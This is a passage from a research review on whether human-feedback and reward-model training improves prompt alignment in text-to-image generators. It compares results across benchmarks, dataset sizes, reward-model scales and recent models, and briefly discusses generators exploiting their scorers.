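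Scores for non-spatial relations barely changed, but this measure varies little between generators. Janus-Pro, FLUX.1-dev and the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium all scored between 0.312 and 0.315. Texture was the only category in which Flow-GRPO's score fell, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their table, so their average gain, from 0.489 to 0.579, may be slightly overstated.

Bhatnagar's other 258 prompts used familiar objects in new combinations, such as three objects in three colours, two kinds of object with a number for each, or a position and colours. The two automatic judges passed 27.2% of the original model's images and 54.6% of the trained model's. The gain in percentage points was about the same as for new objects, but training removed only 38% of the failures. Bhatnagar cautions that the two sets contain different types of prompt, so the difference may not be due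 to the objects alone.

People also checked images for these prompts and found a large gain on the 79 that specified a position. One image from the trained model was correct for 92% of them. When a person looked through up to eight images from the original model, at least one was correct for only 52%. A single image from the original model can't have done better than that, so training must have added at least 40 points. On the remaining prompts, three images from the original model matched one from the trained model. On prompts with two counted objects, the trained model was correct 18 points less often than the best of 16 original images, as picked by a vision-language model.

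Transfer between very different skills seems to be weaker. In Zheng's tests, training on either GenEval or written text improved the other skill only slightly. *Lens* (2026), by Chen, Wei, Wan and colleagues at Microsoft, trained a generator on a broad set of prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini grading each image against a list of requirements. Without the prompts that asked for written text, the generator's average score on one text benchmark was 0.832 instead of 0.869. The paper's results table has no score from before training, so it does not show how much the other prompts helped with text.

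### Long and free-form prompts

DPG-Bench has longer and more complex prompts than either GenEval or the training set for PickScore. Wan and colleagues tested FUDOKI on it after training with each reward:

| Training reward | Objects | Attributes | Relations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.82 | 84.18 | 90.95 | 77.95 |
| PickScore | 84.59 | 83.74 | 89.44 | 78.77 |
| GenEval | 85.40 | 84.28 | 89.48 | 77.86 |

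GenEval training nearly tripled FUDOKI's score for positions on T2I-CompBench++, but its score for relations on DPG-Bench fell slightly. FUDOKI had less room to improve on relations because it already did well on them, but its overall DPG-Bench score of 78 left plenty of room. The PickScore model gained less than a point overall even though its score fell in every separate category, including two not shown here, so the gain is not good evidence of better alignment. Wan's team suggests that the difference in prompt length and complexity may explain the lack of transfer.

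Training on real users' prompts could narrow this gap. *PRDP* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with a reward that combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. It shows better images for complex prompts outside the training set. In Xu's study, where raters judged overall preference, training on users' prompts with ReFL also improved results on new prompts, but reward-weighted training did not.

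The human evaluation of Stable Diffusion 3 on PartiPrompts captions is still the best evidence that human feedback improves alignment on varied prompts. Those captions are more varied than GenEval's templates, though few are as long as DPG-Bench's prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also scored each trained model with several general image scorers. After GenEval training, ImageReward rose from 0.92 to 1.13 and PickScore from 22.18 to 22.42, while the aesthetic score and a measure of image quality fell slightly. These results suggest that the training did no great harm elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence of transfer because the scorers combine prompt alignment and appearance in one score. Over the last part of the training, the GenEval score rose from 0.88 to 0.96 but ImageReward fell from 1.21 to 1.13.

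### Failures of the reward model and of the generator

If a trained generator does badly on new prompts, the reward model may be scoring images for those prompts inaccurately, in which case it needs better labels. If the scores are accurate, the fault may be in what the generator learned from them, and the developer may need more varied training prompts or a better training method.

In Xu's study, best-of-n selection improved on the baseline far more than ReFL did, using the same reward model and new user prompts, so most of ReFL's shortfall evidently came from the training rather than the reward model.

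In Bhatnagar's results, by contrast, the generator did better than its reward. For the 258 new combinations, the original model produced at least one correct image out of 16 for 67.0% of prompts, but choosing the image with the highest GenEval reward gave a correct one for only 43.2%. The generator trained on that reward got 54.6% right with a single image. Selection relies on the one highest score, which may be high because of an error, whereas training averages over many images and prompts. The training prompts were also simpler, so the reward was probably more accurate on them.

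A reward does not have to work on every prompt the generator will later receive, as long as it works on similar training prompts. The gain on objects outside GenEval's categories is an even clearer example of this, since the reward could not have scored those images at all.

The scorer does have to work on the training prompts. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts asking for a certain number of animals, it learned to write text resembling the requested number in the image. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA, the scorer, read the text and accepted the number as correct. More prompts of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake. Reward models trained on human preferences have a similar weakness. ImageReward was close to chance at recognising four objects, so adding prompts with larger numbers would probably help little without a better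 scorer.

### Familiar objects and missing human tests

As in Lee's experiment, the "unseen" objects in all of these tests were missing from the feedback training data but were almost certainly in the generators' pre-training data. So the tests don't show that a generator can learn to draw something new.

Bhatnagar looked for prompts that only the trained model could solve. With up to 128 tries per prompt, the trained model solved 20 that the original model did not, and the original solved 3 that the trained model did not. Given 1,024 tries, the original model solved half of those 20. Most of the rest specified a position and unusual colours, as in "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The original model could surely draw laptops and pizzas, but it almost never combined them this way. So training mostly made rare successes common, and may have made a few new combinations possible.

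Most of the rewards in these tests were also automatic, and none of the tests with 60 training objects and 20 held-out ones used a reward model trained on people's judgements of alignment. The results show that a generator can apply what it learns from a reward to new prompts, but not that it would learn the same things from a reward model trained on human judgements. There is some reason to expect similar transfer, because reinforcement learning uses only the numerical scores, whatever their source. However, scores based on human preferences also reward appearance, and a general change in style may carry over more easily than the ability to count.

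Human tests on unfamiliar prompts are rare. Bhatnagar's (November 2026) is the most careful, but it used short English prompts worded like GenEval's and a generator trained on a reward from a detector. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) includes models trained on preferences and tests them on harder held-out prompts, but it uses the same automatic reward to select and score images. *Lens* shows images for prompts in several languages, but credits this ability to its language encoder, not the feedback training. No 2026 study appears to have used human judges to test whether training on human feedback improves prompt alignment for long prompts or non-English prompts.

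## Whether the gains grow with more feedback and stronger generators

Developers can scale up human feedback by collecting more judgements or by training a larger reward model on them. They can also apply the same feedback to a stronger generator, which has fewer errors left to fix. Few studies vary only one of these factors, and fewer still measure prompt alignment separately from overall preference.

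### What the large datasets ask

The datasets have grown from tens of thousands of judgements in early 2023 to millions, but most of the larger ones record answers to a different question.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the prompts | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's labels | 27,528 images | Templates | Whether the image matched the prompt |
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs | Stable Diffusion users | Overall preference, after separate marks |
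| HPD v2 | 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs | Stable Diffusion users and photo captions | Overall preference |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 851,293 pairs | Visitors to an image-generation website | Which image they liked better |
| Arena votes | More than 5 million pairs | Visitors to the Arena website | Which image they preferred |

Arena is a website where people compare images from two anonymous models. HPD v2 has about half as many distinct pairs as Pick-a-Pic v2, because people judged each HPD v2 pair 1.8 times on average. Some of HPD v2's makers later collected about 1.17 million comparisons to train HPSv3, and included real photographs as well as generated images.

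Only Lee's team asked people to judge only how well images matched the prompt. A larger preference dataset gives a reward model more examples of what people like, but not necessarily many more examples of images with the right or wrong number of objects.

Better generators make this problem worse. For one of their datasets, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, told annotators to choose between images first by how well they matched the prompt, then by distortions, texture and attractiveness, in that order. Images from current generators usually matched the prompt and had no distortions, so most choices depended on texture and attractiveness.

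### From 10,000 votes to 5.6 million

The 2023 studies that varied the amount of feedback measured only the reward model's accuracy. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also measured the effect on the generator. Its authors work at the company that runs Arena and at the University of California, Los Angeles. They trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model in a single pass over Arena votes, saving copies as the number of votes used in training grew. They then used each copy to train FLUX.2-dev, an open 32-billion-parameter generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash, an AI model, compared images from the trained generators with the original generator's images on 1,000 prompts.

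| Votes behind the reward model | Win rate over the original FLUX.2-dev (%) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7 |
| 100,000 | 60.7 |
| 500,000 | 61.1 |
| 5.6 million | 64.2 |

The generator improved with more votes, but the returns diminished sharply. The first tenfold increase added 7 points, and the next 56-fold increase added 3.5. With 1,000 prompts, chance could move each figure by about three points either way, so votes beyond 100,000 may not have helped. The team also ran each experiment only once and reported the best of five checkpoints on these same prompts.

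The low figure for 10,000 votes may understate their value. Each training update used 1,032 pairs, so that copy of the reward model had received only about ten updates. A developer with only 10,000 votes could train on them several times.

Results from a second AI judge add to the doubt about whether the extra votes help. The team repeated the training with PickScore, a much smaller reward model that learned from roughly a tenth as many choices. When Gemini judged, the generator trained on Arena votes won 64.2% of its comparisons with the original, and the one trained with PickScore won 58.1%. When GPT-5.4 judged, the order reversed, with 56.1% for Arena votes and 61.1% for PickScore.

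All of these runs used two other rewards as well. For the faithfulness reward, a language model had split each training prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answered them for each image. The constraint reward penalised unrequested additions, but only for prompts that left little room for them. The table gives win rates over the original FLUX.2-dev with different combinations:

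| Rewards used | Arena votes, Gemini (%) | PickScore, Gemini (%) | Arena votes, GPT-5.4 (%) | PickScore, GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraint | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |

A reward model trained on over five million human votes did not improve FLUX.2-dev by itself. Using the faithfulness reward alone was even worse, with a win rate of about 37% according to both judges. The team found that training on preferences alone led to generic decoration and left out requested content. Ideogram 4, another strong open generator, won only 27% of comparisons with its original version when trained on the Arena reward without the faithfulness and constraint rewards, but 55% when those were added, according to Gemini.

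People also preferred the images from models that had the combined training. In blind votes on Arena, the final version of FLUX.2-dev had an Elo rating 69 points higher than the original, which implies that people would choose its image about 60% of the time. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, which implies about 53%. These votes measure overall preference, with no separate figure for prompt alignment. They also came from the same website as the training data, so they do not test the models on a new group of users.

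### Smaller and cleaner sets

Ban and colleagues also found that choosing training prompts carefully mattered more than having many. A generator trained on 100,000 unfiltered Arena prompts scored 3.6 points lower than one trained on 10,000 prompts that an AI model had selected for clear, detailed visual descriptions.

They then cut the set to 1,000 prompts, with PickScore as the preference reward. The win rate fell from 58.1% to 56.6% with Gemini as the judge, and from 61.1% to 55.5% with GPT-5.4. A small set of prompts can therefore produce much of the gain, but how much depends on the judge. The experiment doesn't show how few human judgements would be enough, because PickScore had already been trained on its full dataset.

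In 2025 the image-generation company Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, a version of FLUX.1 tuned for a particular look. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the developers got better results from a carefully chosen preference dataset of under a million images than from larger sets of mixed quality. Public preference data tended to give the model soft textures and bland, symmetrical compositions. The developers were trying to improve style, so this finding may not apply to prompt alignment. A dataset can also be too small to have much effect. In *Seeing Through Preferences*, about 7,500 human-labelled pairs barely changed how often people ranked the generator's images first.

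### Larger reward models

The clearest evidence that scale improves prompt alignment comes from *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), in which ByteDance's Seed team built reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. The team used them to train FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's own generator, Seedream 3.0. Human evaluators then checked whether the images showed the key elements of 240 prompts.

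The reward model compares two images for the same prompt. Its instructions list what to look for, such as the right objects, accurate text and the requested style. Training went as follows:

1. The generator makes several images for a prompt, and the reward model picks the best as a reference.
2. The generator makes a new image.
3. The reward model reads the prompt, the instructions and both images, and estimates the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the new image is better.
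4. ReFL adjusts the generator's weights to raise that probability.

The team also tested a search method that leaves the generator unchanged. It starts several images from different noise, repeatedly adds and removes noise, and keeps the versions that a simpler form of the reward model scores highest. In the next table, accuracy is the share of pairs from the ImageReward and HPS datasets that the reward model ranked the same way people did, and the other columns are human-judged alignment scores out of 100.

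| Reward model parameters | Accuracy (%) | FLUX.1-dev, trained | Seedream 3.0, trained | Seedream 3.0, search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2 billion | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8 billion | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26 billion | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

Larger reward models clearly produced larger gains overall. On Seedream, the largest raised alignment by 10.7 points and the smallest by 0.8. Training did no better than search with the two smallest reward models but outperformed it with larger ones. With only 240 prompts, differences of about a point mean little.

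GenEval scores also improved, from 0.66 to 0.75 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.69 to 0.79 for Seedream. When Wang's team trained FLUX.1-dev with ReFL and a version of HPSv2, its GenEval score rose by less than 0.03. The RewardDance models were much larger and also had instructions about alignment, so the comparison does not show whether size or instructions mattered more.

Changes other than size also improved the reward model. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, replacing a numerical score with the comparison against a reference raised FLUX.1-dev's alignment from 70.8 to 73.0, about as much as increasing the reward model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Adding written explanations to the reward model's training data raised Seedream's alignment from 81.6 to 83.6. Another AI model wrote the explanations, so not all of this improvement came from human feedback.

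The stronger generator gained more from a better reward model. When RewardDance replaced the 8-billion-parameter reward model with the largest one, Seedream 3.0 improved from 81.6 to 84.8. Seedream 3.0 Lite, a version about a fifth of the size, improved from 65.5 to 67.3. The full model closed 17% of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 5% for the Lite version. A weak generator may produce too few good images for a reward model to reinforce, or it may lack the capacity to draw them.

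The team also argues that large reward models resist reward hacking. Rewards stayed varied with the 26-billion-parameter model, but with the small ones, the rewards for different images became nearly identical late in training, which the team takes as a sign that the generator was making uniform, high-scoring images. This evidence is indirect, because a larger reward model may give more varied scores to the same images.

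The results from Ban's team count against a general claim that larger reward models resist exploitation. Their 27-billion-parameter reward model was as large as the largest in RewardDance, but generators still learned to exploit it. When a prompt asked for the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, the trained FLUX.2-dev produced something close to a photograph. In another case, it added garbled writing to a napkin. Size probably helps a reward model recognise what is in an image, but training on overall preferences can still lead it to score a photographic look higher than the requested style.

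### When the generator is better than the data

Human judgements do not become outdated as quickly as the images they refer to. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-RPO*, compared training methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the stronger SDXL, using Pick-a-Pic v2. These are their results on PartiPrompts:

| Generator and training | CLIP score | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
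|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, untrained | 0.332 | 0.159 | 21.38 | 5.33 |
| Fine-tuned on preferred images | 0.339 | 0.561 | 21.68 | 5.53 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.339 | 0.321 | 21.63 | 5.41 |
| SDXL, untrained | 0.357 | 0.668 | 22.56 | 5.77 |
| Fine-tuned on preferred images | 0.358 | 0.545 | 21.66 | 5.54 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.370 | 1.032 | 22.89 | 5.81 |

Fine-tuning on preferred images raised every score for Stable Diffusion v1.5, but lowered three of the four for SDXL. The two generators ended up with almost the same ImageReward, PickScore and aesthetic scores. We would expect this if imitation pulled both toward the quality of the training images. The team gives a similar explanation. Most of the images in Pick-a-Pic came from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a generator better than Stable Diffusion v1.5 but worse than the finished SDXL.

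SDXL's CLIP score, however, barely changed, so the damage was probably more to the images' appearance than to their alignment with the prompt. Fine-tuning on preferred images also does not always lower SDXL's other scores. In Li's comparison, it raised ImageReward slightly.

Diffusion-DPO, which trains on preference pairs, improved both SDXL and the weaker generator. SDXL gained more in CLIP score, ImageReward and PickScore, and less only in aesthetic score. A stronger generator can still learn how to improve from a comparison between two mediocre images, whereas imitating the preferred image limits it to that image's quality. This test used only automatic scorers, but people also preferred the Diffusion-DPO versions of Stable Diffusion 3.

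Gu's own method, Diffusion-RPO, tries to get more out of each pair by also comparing preferred images with rejected images for other prompts. Each comparison has a weight of

weight = exp(−distance / τ)

before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The distance depends on how different the two images and their prompts are, according to CLIP. Suppose the distance is 0.2 for images of the same prompt and 0.5 for images of different prompts. With τ at 0.5, the second comparison has 55% of the weight of the first. With τ at 0.01, it has almost none. On SDXL, this method scored slightly higher than Diffusion-DPO on appearance and ImageReward, but slightly lower on CLIP score (0.367). A rejected picture of something else can teach a generator about colour and lighting, but it is not much use for learning to draw the right number of dogs.

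### Whether older reward models penalise detail

A dataset of weak images can also affect the reward model. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that scorers based on CLIP or BLIP, including ImageReward and PickScore, give detailed images lower scores. Training with such a scorer could improve Stable Diffusion v1.5, which often misses part of the prompt, but make a strong generator's images less detailed.

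Their argument treats CLIP score as a measure of how much information the prompt and the image share:

CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the image)

Suppose a prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain image includes 8 of those units and 4 units of other detail, for a score of 8 / √(10 × 12) = 0.73. A richer image includes 9 of the prompt's units and 21 of other detail, for a score of 9 / √(10 × 30) = 0.52. The richer image includes more of the prompt's content but scores lower. The formula is an analogy, not derived from how CLIP works, so the argument depends on the experiments.

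In one experiment, a language model added detail to 800 prompts, and six generators made images from both versions. The images from the detailed prompts scored lower on ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, although their aesthetic score rose. The drops were small for the strongest generators. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ImageReward fell from 1.04 to 0.96 and PickScore from 21.95 to 21.85. Some of the decline may be justified, since a longer prompt can lead a generator away from the user's original request.

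In another experiment, the team paired preferred images from Pick-a-Pic with more detailed images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. PickScore rated the detailed image higher in 75% of pairs, HPSv2 in 72% and ImageReward in 58%. This suggests that the older scorers often rate a better image higher even when it contains extra detail, but the team had labelled the detailed image as better in every pair without asking people to compare the two.

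The team's alternative consists of two scores. The ICT score measures how much of the prompt an image contains, without penalizing a good image for extra detail. The HP score rates the image without using the prompt. Both are nearly perfect at picking out the detailed images, which their training data had always ranked highest. But on pairs labelled by people, the two scores combined were right 66% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore.

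Ba's team then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with each reward, using Clark's reward-gradient method. These are the GenEval results:

| Reward | Overall | Counting | Colour | Two objects in two colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| ImageReward | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| HPSv2 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| PickScore | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| ICT | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
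| ICT and HP | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Of the three older preference models, only PickScore lowered the overall score, and most of its losses were on colours. Zheng's team saw a similar but larger fall when they tested a PickScore-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. ImageReward and HPSv2 did not measurably harm alignment, but they did not help much. Training with the ICT score beat the untrained generator by only two points, a small gap given GenEval's errors.

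Ten annotators also compared images for 300 PartiPrompts, judging both how well each image matched the prompt and how attractive it was. The generator trained on the ICT score beat the original 56% of the time, while the one trained on the HP score, which ignores the prompt, won 71%. Appearance evidently influenced these votes strongly, so they are weak evidence about alignment. The team compared its models only with the original and the PickScore version, so the votes also don't show whether ImageReward or HPSv2 would have made the images worse.

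### Feedback training in current models

Many developers now include a feedback stage, but few measure what it adds to alignment. The most useful figures come from Alibaba's Qwen team, which tested Qwen-Image-2.0 before and after reinforcement learning. The two versions had the same pre-training data, captions and size, but the later one had also gone through a final step that combined separate models for generation and editing.

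For alignment, the Qwen team fine-tuned a vision-language model to score each image from 1 to 5. The model checks first for the right objects in the right numbers, then for attributes, positions and actions. An image with the wrong objects or numbers cannot score high, however attractive it is. Separate reward models score aesthetics and portraits. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes all of these rewards as based on human annotations, which makes Qwen-Image-2.0 one of the few current systems to train on human judgements of alignment.

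The team tested both versions with an AI judge trained on more than 130,000 human-labelled examples:

| Score out of 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 57.64 | 59.28 |
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 |
| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 |

Reinforcement learning raised the new model's alignment score by 1.6 points, less than most of its other scores. The original Qwen-Image scored 50.72 on alignment, about seven points below the new model before reinforcement learning. By this measure, the other changes between the two generations improved alignment much more than reinforcement learning did. The training also raised the model's Elo rating in blind votes by 78 points, which implies that people would choose the version with it about 61% of the time, though these votes again measure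 overall preference.

The Seedream results from RewardDance are stronger evidence for the feedback stage, because people judged alignment directly and the models compared started from the same fine-tuned generator. However, Seedream 3.0 is no longer recent. On the Qwen team's benchmark, alignment rose from 56.64 for Seedream 4.0 to 58.90 for Seedream 5.0, but comparing releases doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback rather than other changes.

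*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of feedback training for Krea 2, which was released in June 2026. The team first trained the model on a large set of synthetic preference pairs, then on choices made by staff who knew its weaknesses. With ordinary DPO, the model often became less likely to produce the preferred image as well as the rejected one, and artefacts appeared in its pictures. The team changed the loss to reduce this problem.

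Krea then used reinforcement learning with four rewards. It trained the aesthetic reward, which it calls the main driver of this stage, on human comparisons. Much of the training signal for prompt following came instead from a judge model that checks each image against a list of the prompt's requirements. The team reports no prompt-alignment scores from before and after either stage. Testing the finished product would not isolate the effect of the feedback either, because Krea 2 also rewrites short prompts into detailed ones.

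*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a newer model whose reinforcement learning gives even more weight to automatic judging of alignment. A judge model scores six aspects of alignment, including counts, relations and written text, along with technical quality. The reward is 70% alignment and 30% quality. The developers begin reinforcement learning only once the model regularly produces some good images for a prompt, so that there are good examples to reinforce.

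Tencent used several reinforcement learning methods to train HunyuanImage 3.0 and credits them with helping the model understand what users want, according to DeepLearning.AI's *HunyuanImage-3.0 uses reinforcement learning and thinking tokens to better understand prompts*. The company did not disclose the reward model, so the role of human judgements in that training is unknown.
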